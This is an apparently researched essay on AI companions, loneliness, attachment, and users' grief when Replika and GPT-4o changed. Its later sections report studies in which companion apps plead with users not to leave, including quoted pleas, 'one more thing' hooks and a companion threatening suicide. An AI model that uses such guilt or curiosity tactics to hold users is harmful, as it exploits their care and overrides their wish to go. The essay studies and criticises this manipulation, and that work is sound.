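| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365 adults, 28 days | Carrying on as usual | Rose, in a trial able to detect about 0.06 standard deviations |

### Why the results differ

The trials conflict less than they seem to, partly because they measured different things. De Freitas and colleagues asked people how lonely they felt just before and just after a chat, while the longer trials measured whether people's lives had become less lonely. A person can feel less lonely after a chat without their life becoming less lonely. The students who texted Sam, for example, were in a less negative mood after their chats than students who wrote in a journal, but they were no less lonely two weeks later. The evidence for relief also comes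 from what people say they feel, since heart-rate measurements have not shown that talking to a chatbot relaxes the body.

The control groups also did very different things. In the 15-minute experiment, the control group had to sit and do nothing, without a device, a pet or another person. They tended to report feeling lonelier afterwards, so almost any activity would have looked good by comparison. The French control group lived as usual, which for most people includes friends, family and television, so an AI conversation has to be much more valuable to improve on that.

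However, the French comparison cannot separate the effect of the AI from the effect of thinking about one's problems every day. Fréget and colleagues predicted that the conversations might either help people work through their concerns or encourage them to dwell on them. A woman who spends ten minutes every evening describing her quarrel with her sister might feel worse by the end of the month even if she only writes in a notebook. A third group that wrote about personal matters every day would have shown whether the AI caused the effect.

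Kirk's results give this explanation some support, because emotional conversations left people slightly worse off than political ones with the same model. But Fang and colleagues found no significant difference between personal and non-personal conversations. An AI could also make brooding worse by taking the user's side, which a notebook cannot do. Fréget told Osmonbekov that some conversations may reinforce grievances and make people a little less inclined to go out or call someone.

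The UBC trial had only about 100 students in each group, so it could easily have missed a change as small as the French experiment could detect. A finding of no effect in one trial and slight harm in another may therefore reflect the same small effect.

Perhaps the most important difference is whether people chose to use the AI or were assigned to use it. People who download a companion app because they are lonely differ from people told by a researcher to talk to a chatbot every day. Random assignment is needed to find out what effects the AI has, but trials that use it mostly recruit people who would not have sought out an AI companion. Few of the students kept texting Sam after the trial ended. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher on that trial, points out that students have plenty of chances to meet people, and that AI companions might be more useful to isolated groups such as elderly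 adults.

Osmonbekov mentions a pilot programme in New York in which loneliness declined among nearly 1,000 older adults who used a chatbot. That is encouraging, but people often join such programmes when they feel particularly bad, and some would have improved anyway. A convincing trial would need to compare them with similar adults who waited a few months for their chatbot.

Researchers could ask a random half of existing users to stop using their AI companion for several weeks. If those who stopped became less lonely, the companion had probably been taking the place of something better. If they became lonelier, either it had been helping them or they missed it. Many of the most attached users, whom the trial would most need, would probably refuse to take part.

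### A year of survey answers

The best year-long evidence comes from *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), for which Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. No trial has assigned people to an AI companion for that long.

People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later. People whose social use of chatbots had increased also tended to feel more isolated four months after that. Folk told 404 Media that both effects were small and about equal in size. He cautioned against calling this a spiral, because other changes in people's lives could cause both.

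The second finding is also less secure than the first. It appeared when Folk and Dunn measured emotional isolation with a single question. When they used a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling more disconnected. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution.

Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that 2,149 people answered at least one survey but only 979 answered all four. If those who dropped out were lonelier or busier than the rest, the results could be misleading. In each survey, between 26% and 30% of participants were using chatbots socially, which included asking for advice about life decisions. Someone who had asked ChatGPT whether to change jobs would count as a social user, as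 would someone who talks to the same companion chatbot every night.

Surveying people repeatedly helps show which change came first, but the earlier change may not have caused the later one. A man whose marriage is slowly failing might start confiding in a chatbot in spring and feel much more alone by autumn, whatever the chatbot wrote to him. Folk and Dunn asked about breakups, but that question could miss a marriage that is unhappy for years before it ends.

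## Users' grief when Replika and ChatGPT changed

Luka took away companions that people had chosen for themselves when it changed Replika in 2023, and OpenAI did the same with ChatGPT in 2025 and 2026. None of the month-long trials did this. Thousands of users were already writing about their chatbots on public forums, so researchers could compare their posts from before and after the changes. These posts are the main evidence that losing an AI causes separation distress.

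### Replika in 2023

Replika subscribers can make their companion a friend, partner, spouse, sibling or mentor, and about half of users have a romantic relationship with it. In early 2023, a subscription also included erotic roleplay, in which the companion flirted and exchanged sexual messages. On 3 February, the Italian data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company responded by tightening its age checks and removing erotic roleplay for everyone, including adults outside Italy (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*).

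After the update, Replika companions that used to engage in erotic roleplay answered "let's change the subject". Users did not know why this had happened or how long it would last. Some described heartbreak and sexual rejection, and moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. Only subscribers had had access to erotic roleplay, but the update apparently changed the personalities of other users' companions too. On 24 March, Replika's developer, Luka, let everyone who had joined before 1 February go back to the earlier version. According to *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026), Italy fined the company €5 million in 2025 and still bans the app.

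Some months after the Replika update, another companion app, Soulmate, shut down. Replika users could still talk to something with their companion's name, but Soulmate users could not. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports that Soulmate users held digital funerals. It also summarises research by Banks, who found that they wavered between seeing the loss as a product going out of date, a breakup and a literal death.

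### GPT-4o in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and withdrew ChatGPT's earlier models, including GPT-4o, which many users liked for its warmth. The new model was reportedly colder and flattered people less. In The Guardian's *AI lovers grieve loss of ChatGPT's old model* (2025), one user compared the change to "saying goodbye to someone I know". Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o* notes, however, that a large proportion of users praised GPT-5 as more professional and capable, while others called it "mechanical" and "rigid".

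Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the sudden removal a mistake, and the company brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. But users quoted in Futurism's *404 Boyfriends* said that their companions were still different and that GPT-4o would no longer talk about sex. In January 2026, OpenAI gave users two weeks' notice that it would retire the model for good on 13 February. The Guardian reports that some users took the date, the day before Valentine's Day, as deliberate mockery.

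Chinese users had a similar experience later that year. Some described an "emotional void" after a government ban on AI services "that lead to emotional dependence" took effect in July, according to Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026).

### What users wrote before and after

The main study of the Replika and GPT-5 updates appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026. According to Boles, De Freitas and his co-authors classified 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each update. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forums and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forums. Posts expressing sadness and anger about a loss also became more common, particularly among Replika users. Many wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else".

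Some posts described the change as the loss of an attachment figure. About 20% of these posts on the Replika forums and 15% on the ChatGPT forums also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope", which may or may not reflect a clinical condition. According to De Freitas, people who wrote about their chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely than others to want the old version back.

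The 2024 version of the study, which covered only Replika, ruled out two simple explanations. Negative posts did not become more common in the same weeks of 2022, so the time of year was not responsible. They did not become more common after another Replika update in June 2023 either, so people were not just complaining about change in general.

In the same data, however, total posts rose from about 93 a day before the update to about 374 a day after it, and even positive posts more than doubled, from 24 a day to 60. Many of the people complaining in February may not have posted in January, and a single upset user can write dozens of posts. A rise in negative posts therefore doesn't show what share of users were upset. The 2024 version also put the rise at only about 11 percentage points, so the estimate depends on the researchers' method.

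Grief is also hard to tell apart from a customer's anger. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events* describes a study of posts protesting the loss of GPT-4o. Only about 13% to 17% of the posts used the language of grief or attachment, regardless of how strongly the writer complained of being forced to switch. About half of the posts that used words like "forced" demanded rights of some kind, compared with 15% of posts with little or no such language. The sample was small, but it suggests that many protesters mainly resented having no say.

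*Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* suggests instead that Replika users' reactions resembled withdrawal from an addictive behaviour. Withdrawal and grief can look alike in a forum post, but different things should relieve them. Any app that offers erotic roleplay should satisfy someone who craves it, but not someone who has lost a particular partner.

Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, reviewed 14 studies of people whose AI companions had changed or disappeared. They cite reports that some users exported their old conversations and tried to rebuild the same companion on another platform, which craving alone would not explain. Other users refused to talk to any chatbot again.

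### Expected mourning for a Replika, a pet and a brand

De Freitas and colleagues also used a survey to try to separate mourning from disappointment. They asked 120 Replika users to imagine that each of seven things ceased to exist: their Replika, a pet, and their favourite app, brand, game character, voice assistant and car. For each, participants rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they agreed that they would be disappointed or frustrated, that they would mourn, and that life would have less meaning.

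Participants' average mourning score was 64 for their Replika, 75 for a pet, 55 for a game character and 47 for a brand. But they expected to be just as disappointed by losing a favourite app as by losing their Replika, with scores of about 75 for each. This is good evidence that people regard losing a companion as a different kind of loss from losing a useful product.

The survey measured what people thought they would feel, though, and included no questions about losing a friend or relative. The researchers also recruited participants through Replika's official forums, with the help of its chief executive, so they probably reached its most enthusiastic users. Almost half of the participants saw their Replika as a partner.

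The same paper contains the survey of 101 users who felt closer to their Replika than to anyone but a close family member. They felt about as close to colleagues and acquaintances as to the apps and brands they used, and the researchers suspect they were more reclusive than average. In a similar survey, ChatGPT users rated it as less close than every human relationship they were asked about. Such closeness therefore seems typical of people who seek out a companion app and keep using it, rather than of chatbot users in general.

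### How far forum posters represent users

The 2024 analysis covered posts by 3,784 people, while Replika had about 2.5 million users. De Freitas told Boles that he expects people who post on Reddit to react more strongly than the average user, perhaps because they have fewer friends offline.

An experiment with more ordinary users found no sign of a painful loss. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became slightly less lonely, met more people in person and spent more time socialising. They were still less lonely two weeks after resuming AI use. Some said they had asked other people for help with tasks they would normally have given to AI.

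These participants had volunteered and knew they would get ChatGPT back, and about 84% used AI mostly for productivity. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how someone reacts when an AI partner of two years vanishes, but it shows that the grief on the forums is not a typical response to losing access to a chatbot. That grief can still matter a great deal, even if the few thousand people who feel it are a tiny fraction of users.

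### Do users mourn a model, a character or a shared history?

The Replika update removed a behaviour without deleting anyone's companion, yet users felt that their companion had gone. Their shared history was evidently not enough to make it feel like the same companion. De Freitas and colleagues explain this with research on how people judge whether someone is still the same person. Changes in moral character or personality seem to matter more than lost memories, including to families of people with degenerative brain diseases. Users saw this kind of personality change when an affectionate companion suddenly turned them away.

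The Guardian reports that users who lost GPT-4o could recreate their companions' memories and quirks on other models, such as Anthropic's Claude, but said that nothing compared to 4o. This is a rough, unplanned version of the memory-transfer test proposed for voles' artificial counterparts, and it suggests that the underlying model matters too. But the users knew which model they were talking to, and a written description can capture only part of a character. They may have missed the part of their companion's personality that they could not put into words.

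Many users nevertheless believe that a companion can survive a new model. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) draws on 13 interviews, 43 survey responses and more than 41,000 Reddit posts and comments. It describes how users work to preserve their companions through updates, for example by writing instructions for how the companions should behave. There would be little point in this if the companion were simply the model.

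Poonsiriwong and colleagues studied posts from five Reddit forums and similarly found that users distinguish their companion from the technology it runs on. Some Replika users called their companions "lobotomized", which implies that the companions were still there but someone had damaged them. People who thought a change was reversible tended to get stuck in repeated attempts to fix it. Those who ended the relationship themselves found more closure, though not always. One married man deleted an app because he was spending too much time with its character, a female knight who protected him. He wrote that he felt empty and broken, although he knew "she was just lines of code".

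Users probably differ in which changes to an AI companion would make it a different partner for them. This makes selectivity harder to test than in voles, because researchers first have to find out what those changes are for each user.

### The argument that AI companions meet all four markers

De Freitas argues that these relationships are attachments because they show four markers: users want to stay close to the AI, feel distress when separated from it, and treat it as both a safe haven and a secure base.

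For the first, he cites interviews with 14 Replika users who talked to their companion every day. Some kept the app open while they worked, or chatted with their companion before bed. For the second, he relies on the forum posts and the mourning survey.

His evidence for a safe haven includes the experiments in which chatting with a companion relieved loneliness. He also cites two surveys. In one, 12% of 1,060 American teenagers used AI companions for emotional or mental health support. In the other, 3% of Replika users said the app had helped stop them from taking their own lives. In a six-week trial, students given a companion designed to promote wellness had better wellbeing by the end than students without one.

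The students in that trial also felt more connected to their university. De Freitas counts this as evidence of a secure base, because it suggests that the companion helped them in the rest of their lives. In the survey of teenagers, 18% used companions to practise social interactions. In another study, people who saw their companion as more humanlike reported larger effects on their relationships with other people. De Freitas accepts that the case for a secure base is the weakest of the four, since researchers have rarely compared these effects with those of other kinds of support.

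De Freitas calls AI companions "hyper attachment objects" that provoke unusually strong attachment because they are always available, validating and apparently non-judgmental. His data only partly support this. Replika users reported feeling closer to their companion than to a close friend, but they felt closer still to a close family member and expected to mourn a pet more than their companion.

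### Reviews that reach a more cautious verdict

In a 2026 review, Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and their colleagues applied the same four markers to 12 studies of robots and chatbots, but judged that the studies did not show true attachment, according to *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026). They also found no convincing evidence of a distinct behavioural addiction, which counts against the withdrawal interpretation as well.

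One of the 12 was a survey of students who used Replika, and 90% of them felt moderate to high social support from it. Impram and Szabo's team would count that as companionship rather than attachment, because a person can feel supported by someone without depending on them for security.

The review's original search records had not survived, so the team had to reconstruct its selection of studies and does not claim to have found them all. The review covers research only up to 2025, before the *Nature Human Behaviour* study came out. It assesses the quality of the evidence and leaves open whether attachments to AI exist. Alcívar Ponce and colleagues are similarly careful, concluding only that losing a companion may have effects that resemble a breakup, or a grief that other people do not take seriously.

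### What attachment questionnaires measure

Fan Yang and Atsushi Oshio of Waseda University in Japan developed a questionnaire, the Experiences in Human-AI Relationships Scale, that measures attachment anxiety and avoidance toward AI. People who score high on anxiety want emotional reassurance from AI and worry that its responses will be inadequate. People who score high on avoidance are uncomfortable with closeness to AI and prefer to keep their distance.

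Psychologists use the same two dimensions to describe people's style of relating to each other, and a person can have a style without having a bond. A high anxiety score may also reflect the user more than the AI. Dolan mentions a study in which people who worried about rejection by other people reported more problematic chatbot use.

Waseda University's *Attachment Theory* (2025) reports that nearly 75% of participants turned to AI for advice and about 39% saw it as a constant, dependable presence. Asking for advice is hardly a sign of attachment, since people also seek it from those they aren't attached to. The 39% result is more relevant because an attachment figure has to seem available, but people can also depend on things without being attached to them. The university says the findings do not mean that people are forming genuine attachments to AI. *Neuroticism predicts stronger emotional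 bonds with AI chatbots* (Petrova, 2025) describes another questionnaire study, which concluded that the tie rests more on habit and trust than on deep emotional connection.

### Judging the criteria one at a time

De Freitas and his critics disagree mainly about how much evidence each criterion needs. He accepts findings that fit a criterion, while Impram and Szabo's team asks whether a study has shown attachment rather than something milder. The table applies the team's stricter standard to Ainsworth's criteria and lists safe haven and secure base on separate rows.

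| Criterion | Evidence so far | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The tie lasts | Some users still mourned GPT-4o six months after OpenAI first replaced it | Studies that follow the same users for years |
| It matters emotionally | Replika users feel closer to it than to a close friend | Surveys of less devoted users |
| The person seeks contact | Daily use, often as part of a routine | A way to tell seeking from habit |
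| Separation causes distress | Well documented in posts after both updates | Measurements of the same users before and after a loss |
| The figure is irreplaceable | Users rejected newer models and copies | A choice between equally warm companions |
| Safe haven | Users report comfort and relief | A test of whom they turn to when frightened |
| Secure base | Users report effects on their social lives | A test of whether they explore more when the companion is available |

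Distress at loss is the criterion with the best evidence, but it cannot establish attachment alone. The Replika update is an odd example of separation because the companion still answered. Users may have been reacting to the change in its responses, like infants in the still-face experiment. The closure of Soulmate and the final retirement of GPT-4o are better examples of separation.

To test whether an AI companion serves as a safe haven, researchers need to observe users under threat. They could tell long-time users that they are about to give a speech in front of strict judges, then let them choose whether to wait with their own companion, an unfamiliar but equally warm one, or a friend on the phone. The same people would choose from the same options on a calm day. If the companion were an attachment figure, users should choose it more often when they were frightened. If they chose it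 equally often on both days, they would probably just enjoy its company. Surveys cannot separate these possibilities, because someone who says that a chatbot comforts them may turn to it only when nobody else is awake.

Since De Freitas wrote, the evidence from trials has become less favourable to the idea that an AI can serve as a secure base. He objected that the best studies suggesting that AI replaces human company had no comparison group without AI. The large French experiment had one, and the people assigned to talk to an AI spent less time with friends and family. But most of them were not attached to the AI, and a secure base should help only someone who is attached to it.

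Researchers could test this better by recruiting shy people who already rely on an AI companion and agree to lose access to it in randomly chosen weeks. If the companion is a secure base, they should accept more invitations and try more new things in the weeks when they know it will be there afterwards. If they go out more in the weeks without it, it is probably replacing other company.

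## Companion apps that plead with users not to leave

The users who mourned Replika and GPT-4o lost companions they wanted to keep. When users want to leave, some companion apps plead with them to stay. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, measured how often this happens and whether it works.

### How six apps replied to a goodbye

The researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to software. They searched three sets of real conversations for phrases such as "goodbye" and "gtg", and found them in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations. Longer conversations were more likely to include a goodbye. An app can therefore often detect that someone is about to leave in time to reply.

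The researchers then audited six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion. After that, the researchers sent a prewritten goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the reply. They collected 200 replies from each app, starting afresh each time, and two of the researchers judged which replies were emotionally manipulative.

These made up 59% of replies on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five apps. The sixth app, Flourish, produced none. Flourish promotes wellbeing and is a public benefit corporation, a company legally committed to some public good.

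The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics. One reply that implied emotional harm read, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" The researchers later tested five of the tactics in an experiment, and the last column of the table shows how long people stayed.

| Tactic | What the reply does | Share of manipulative replies | Average stay after the reply |
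|---|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving will hurt the companion | 21% | 42 seconds |
| Pressure to respond | Presses the user with questions | 20% | 55 seconds |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 98 seconds |
| Restraint | Describes holding the user back | 13% | 63 seconds |
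| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had not said it | 3% | Not tested |
| Plain goodbye, for comparison | Wishes the user well | – | 16 seconds |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic. The most common tactic is also the mildest. A friend might well say "You're leaving already?", and the total would be much lower if such remarks were considered harmless.

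The audit does not show that the companies wanted these replies. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and a possessive character may behave as its creator intended. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether developers' instructions or the models' training produced the pleas. A long relationship can't explain them, though, since each companion and its "user" had exchanged only four messages.

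### Why people stayed

In the experiment, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then said goodbye. Jessie replied with either a plain goodbye or one of five pleas. Participants could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes, and did not know they would earn a bonus for staying.

All five pleas kept people longer than the plain goodbye did. The most effective was a hook, in which Jessie wrote that there was "one more thing" to say. People who got it sent 3.6 more messages on average, compared with 0.23 after a plain goodbye. The paper's headline figure is a rise in engagement of up to 14 times, but in a single chat this means about three extra messages and 80 extra seconds.

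Participants then rated how they felt when they read Jessie's reply. Curiosity helped explain why the hook worked. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages after the pleas, but not why they stayed longer. They may have written a quick complaint and left. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the effects.

The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people answered a plea. About three quarters of them repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% were polite about it. One assured Jessie, "You have been more than enough."

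Politeness may explain part of the result, since most of the pleas called for an answer and the plain goodbye did not. A friendly question about the user's plans for tomorrow might have kept people nearly as long, but the experiment did not test this.

A second experiment, with 1,160 people, found that the hook worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. In a third, 1,137 people read a short exchange from an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. Ratings averaged 46 out of 100 after a plain goodbye, 43 after the hook, 70 after the plea of need and 74 after the restraint. The hook and the plain goodbye did not differ significantly. The hook, which kept people longest, therefore seems to carry the least risk for a company. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), a more recent summary of the research from Harvard VPAL, adds that people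 who sense a manipulative intent are less likely to stay out of curiosity.

### The wish to look after a companion

Attachment leads people to seek protection and comfort. A separate motivational system, the caregiving system, leads them to protect and comfort someone who appears to be in need, as parents do when a baby cries. De Freitas argues that companion apps exploit the caregiving system, and calls this "caregiving-system capture". When a companion appears distressed, the user wants to comfort it, so leaving means feeling guilty as well as losing a source of comfort.

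De Freitas suggests that AI companions may draw people away from each other because users spend on the AI some of the care they would otherwise give to people. The usual explanation is that a chatbot satisfies the need for company. He expects the greatest risk among adolescents and among older people who have lost the relatives or pets they used to look after.

The caregiving system can respond without attachment, even to machines much simpler than chatbots. *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) describes the Tamagotchi, a toy released in 1996 with a digital creature that died if its owner neglected it. Owners knew it was not sentient and still became very attached to it in the everyday sense, but they can hardly have turned to it for protection. The sociologist Sherry Turkle called the instincts that such toys trigger "Darwinian buttons". A plea might therefore work on someone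 who is not attached to an AI in Ainsworth's sense.

The experiments show that pleas can prolong a chat, but they do not show that the caregiving system is the reason. If anything, they count against that idea, because guilt did not explain why people stayed, and the plea that appealed most directly to their care kept them for the shortest time. De Freitas and colleagues had doubted that people would feel much guilt after a 15-minute acquaintance. That doubt is reasonable, so a fair test would need to study longer relationships.

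So far, that evidence consists of users' own accounts. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 young adults about their romantic relationships with AI companions, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chats. One woman's companion asked her repeatedly every morning whether she really loved him, and she kept swearing that she did. When a man mentioned that he was tired of studying, his companion replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He immediately asked what was worrying it.

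When another woman tried to break up with her AI companion, it wrote that it would kill itself if she left. It was playing a book character with a mental illness, so the threat may have been part of the role. The threat still scared her so much that she is afraid to try another AI relationship.

Some users feel guilty even without an explicit plea. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a user describes feeling guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, "even though I knew it was not real". *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) quotes a woman who felt guilty for spending too little time with a chatbot she believed had saved her life.

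These accounts show that some users feel responsible for an AI. They can't show how common the feeling is, because Chen and Hiniker recruited some of their participants from people who had posted about their relationships online. They also don't show that guilt keeps people talking longer.

De Freitas makes two predictions that would test his account:

- Making people more attached to a companion, for example through repeated conversations, should make its pleas more effective.
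- Guilt and a sense of responsibility should help explain why some users see less of other people, even after researchers account for the comfort these users get from the AI.

Neither has been properly tested. The experiment that compared five-minute conversations with 15-minute ones used only the hook, which works through curiosity. Ten extra minutes are also unlikely to create an attachment.

### Deception, manipulation and misplaced care

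Suppose Helen talks most evenings to a companion app called Rosa. She enjoys the conversations and knows that Rosa is software. One night she says she has to go to bed because of an early appointment, and Rosa replies that it will be lonely until morning.

Helen doesn't believe her companion is lonely, any more than a reader believes that a character in a novel is really pining. If the plea did make her believe it, it would deceive her, because there is no good evidence that the companion is lonely. Michal Luria, who studies people's relationships with computers at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Karpas that very few users are unaware that they are talking to an AI.

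However, someone can know that a companion is an AI and still think it has feelings. In *Digital Companionship* (2025), 27.7% of Replika users and 8.9% of ChatGPT users believed that AI was already sentient. These users might not see Rosa's message as fiction. A novel also can't answer a reader who asks whether its characters are real, whereas one companion in Chen and Hiniker's study insisted that its existence was "simply the truth". The charge of deception is therefore serious when an app makes such claims in earnest or to people likely to believe them, but it does not apply to Helen.

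Rosa's message can manipulate Helen without deceiving her. It gives her no good reason to miss sleep, but it makes leaving feel unkind. Knowing that Rosa is software may not protect Helen, since the participants in the experiments knew that Jessie was a chatbot and still stayed longer, though not because they were enjoying themselves.

When a chatbot message offers "one more thing" to keep a user from leaving, there may be nothing to tell until the user stays and the model makes something up. Thrillers also use curiosity to keep people up at night, and few readers complain, but readers choose a thriller for its suspense, and the author has usually written the next chapter.

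Helen might enjoy a clingy character. If she had chosen one knowing that it would plead with her at bedtime, she would have little reason to complain. The objection is much stronger when an app pleads by default with people who have just said they want to go. The complaint about manipulation is the hardest of the three to answer, because it does not depend on what the user believes about the AI.

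The third complaint is that Helen wastes her care on something that cannot benefit from it. But few parents would call it a waste when a child puts a doll to bed, even though it does the doll no good. Helen may miss looking after patients and enjoy reassuring Rosa, and that pleasure benefits her.

The complaint is convincing when users neglect themselves or other people to look after an AI, and testing De Freitas's second prediction would help show how often that happens. A doll does not object when a child goes out to play, but one of Chen and Hiniker's participants had a companion that acted jealous of her boyfriend, so she started calling him her "boy best friend" when she talked to it.

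### If the companion did have feelings

The complaint about misplaced care would be wrong if Rosa could be lonely and Helen's kindness helped. But the pleas in the audit are poor evidence of loneliness. They came after four messages from a stranger, and their frequency ranged from zero on one app to 59% on another. That range is easier to explain by how people built the apps and characters than by how lonely the AI systems were. If an AI did have needs, routine pleas like these would make a sincere one harder to recognise.

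Even if a companion app had real feelings, they would not excuse manipulation. A man who threatens suicide to stop his partner leaving may be in real despair, but he is still putting her under terrible pressure. The company would also be more to blame than if the app felt nothing, because it would have created something that suffers whenever a customer leaves, and then left the customer to relieve it.

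### How general-purpose models respond to affection

De Freitas and colleagues tested only companion apps, although many people use a general-purpose assistant for company. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) tested how four general-purpose models respond to users who treat them as companions. The researchers identified 31 themes in 53 detailed Reddit posts about such relationships, including giving the AI a name and preferring it to people. They then used language models to write 368 messages on these themes.

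Another model, Qwen-3, labelled the replies for behaviour that encourages companionship, such as uncritical agreement, human-like expressions of feeling, attempts to prolong the conversation and suggestions that AI is better than human company. It also labelled behaviour that sets limits, such as recommending friends or professionals, explaining what a program cannot do and declining a human role.

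All four models encouraged companionship more than they set limits. Google's Gemma-3 encouraged it most and Microsoft's Phi-4 least, with OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet in between. When users wrote about love or friendship, Claude was the most likely to resist being treated as a person. When they wrote about troubles such as grief or loneliness, Claude set limits as rarely as Gemma-3, while o3-mini set them more often. Suggesting that AI is better than human company was the least common of the behaviours that encourage companionship.

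Kaffee and colleagues conclude that models set fewer limits when users are more vulnerable, which they find especially worrying. The results for o3-mini suggest that this isn't equally true of every model. People could also disagree about which replies are better. When a user mentioned anxiety and depression, Phi-4 suggested a mental health professional, while Claude wrote that the user's feelings were valid. Only Phi-4's reply sets a limit, but a distressed person might need both. The scores therefore describe a model's style better than they measure harm.

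According to *CoMPASS* (2026), a later version of INTIMA added OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 mini, and most replies still encouraged companionship. Developers have released many newer models since, so these results describe the assistants of 2025 better than the ones people use now.

INTIMA also tests only a model's reply to a single message, whereas relationships develop over many. *CoMPASS* cites a study by Ibrahim and colleagues that tracked 14 behaviours. For nine of them, at least half of instances first appeared after the opening exchange. Human-like behaviour in one reply also made such behaviour more likely in the next. *CoMPASS* therefore measures how a model responds as a user's behaviour escalates over a whole conversation.

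*The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) takes a similar approach to conversations about mental health. Its simulated patients gradually press a model to overstep its limits. Some follow a fixed path, while others make more extreme requests as soon as the model gives way. Even a kind phrase like "I'll always be here" can be a problem in these conversations because it can sound like a promise.

*CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) reports that a team at Carnegie Mellon University is also developing simulated users. The team hopes developers will eventually use them to test how a model behaves as a relationship develops, before releasing it to real people. These tests could include simulated users saying goodbye. None of INTIMA's 31 themes is about leaving, so the benchmark cannot show whether a general-purpose assistant would plead with a user to stay after months of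 daily conversation.

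## What designers owe a dependent user, in ethics and in law

Suppose a doctor prescribes a sleeping pill that works well, and a year later her patient can't sleep without it. He would choose the pill again. She still can't simply stop renewing the prescription, because stopping suddenly could leave him worse off than before he started. She knew the pill could cause dependence, and he can only get it through her.

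Similar reasoning applies to a company whose users come to depend on an AI companion:

1. The company knows that some users will come to depend on the companion.
2. Losing it suddenly harms these users, rather than just depriving them of something they enjoyed.
3. The company controls whether the companion changes or ends, and how.
4. Anyone who knowingly makes people dependent on something must take reasonable care over how they change or withdraw it.

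If these premises are true, the company owes its dependent users reasonable care even if they welcome the dependence.

Companies can hardly deny knowing about users' dependence after users' reactions to the Replika and GPT-4o changes. Khan and Blagrove point out that commercial systems also optimise for retention and engagement, which predict emotional reliance.

The claim that sudden loss does harm needs more support. Khan and Blagrove base it on social baseline theory. They argue that if someone's body has adjusted to having a partner, losing the partner doesn't return the person to where they started, because the body must resume work it had stopped doing alone. Some of this dependence would appear only under stress, for example as a larger cortisol response before an exam. Some might affect sleep or resting heart rate all the time without the user noticing.

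This describes what would happen if an AI companion regulated its user's body, which no study has yet shown it does. The grief on user forums is better evidence of harm, though only for a minority of users. A company usually can't tell which users those are, which is a reason to start with protections cheap enough to give everyone.

### Adult choice, old cars and a village pub

The objection that adults may depend on whatever they like is a good argument against banning companions, but not against requiring notice before companions change, since notice gives adults more choice. Khan and Blagrove agree with the objection, and add that the right response to an established dependence is continuity rather than prohibition.

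Users who accept an app's terms of service on the first evening have little way of knowing how losing it will feel months later, which weakens a company's claim that they accepted the risk. Khan and Blagrove want researchers who run separation experiments to ask volunteers for consent again before the separation begins, because volunteers who agreed before meeting the robot couldn't have known what the separation would feel like.

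Discontinuing an AI companion differs from discontinuing a car model, which few people think wrongs the owners, even those who are attached to their cars. The owners keep their cars, whereas a companion can vanish from every user's phone on the same day. Companions, unlike cars, are also designed to ask about the user's day and remember the answer. Still, what designers owe a user depends on the kind of attachment, and someone who likes a chatbot the way other people like an old car is owed little more than any other customer.

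There are limits to what a company owes even a very dependent user. A village pub may be the only place where a widower talks to anyone, but its owner may still retire. She should give him some months' notice, but she needn't keep the pub open for the rest of his life. Similarly, a user's dependence is a much better reason for duties about how a company shuts down a companion than for a duty to run it forever. These duties are stronger for a company that designed its product to make people dependent than for a pub owner who only sold drinks.

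### Duties that match the mechanisms

Advance notice can help with separation distress because it gives people time to save conversations, say goodbye and arrange to be with a friend, though it can't prevent grief. Replika's users had to guess what had happened, whereas GPT-4o's users had two weeks to prepare for its final retirement. Khan and Blagrove suggest that the notice period should be longer for systems that have been in use longer.

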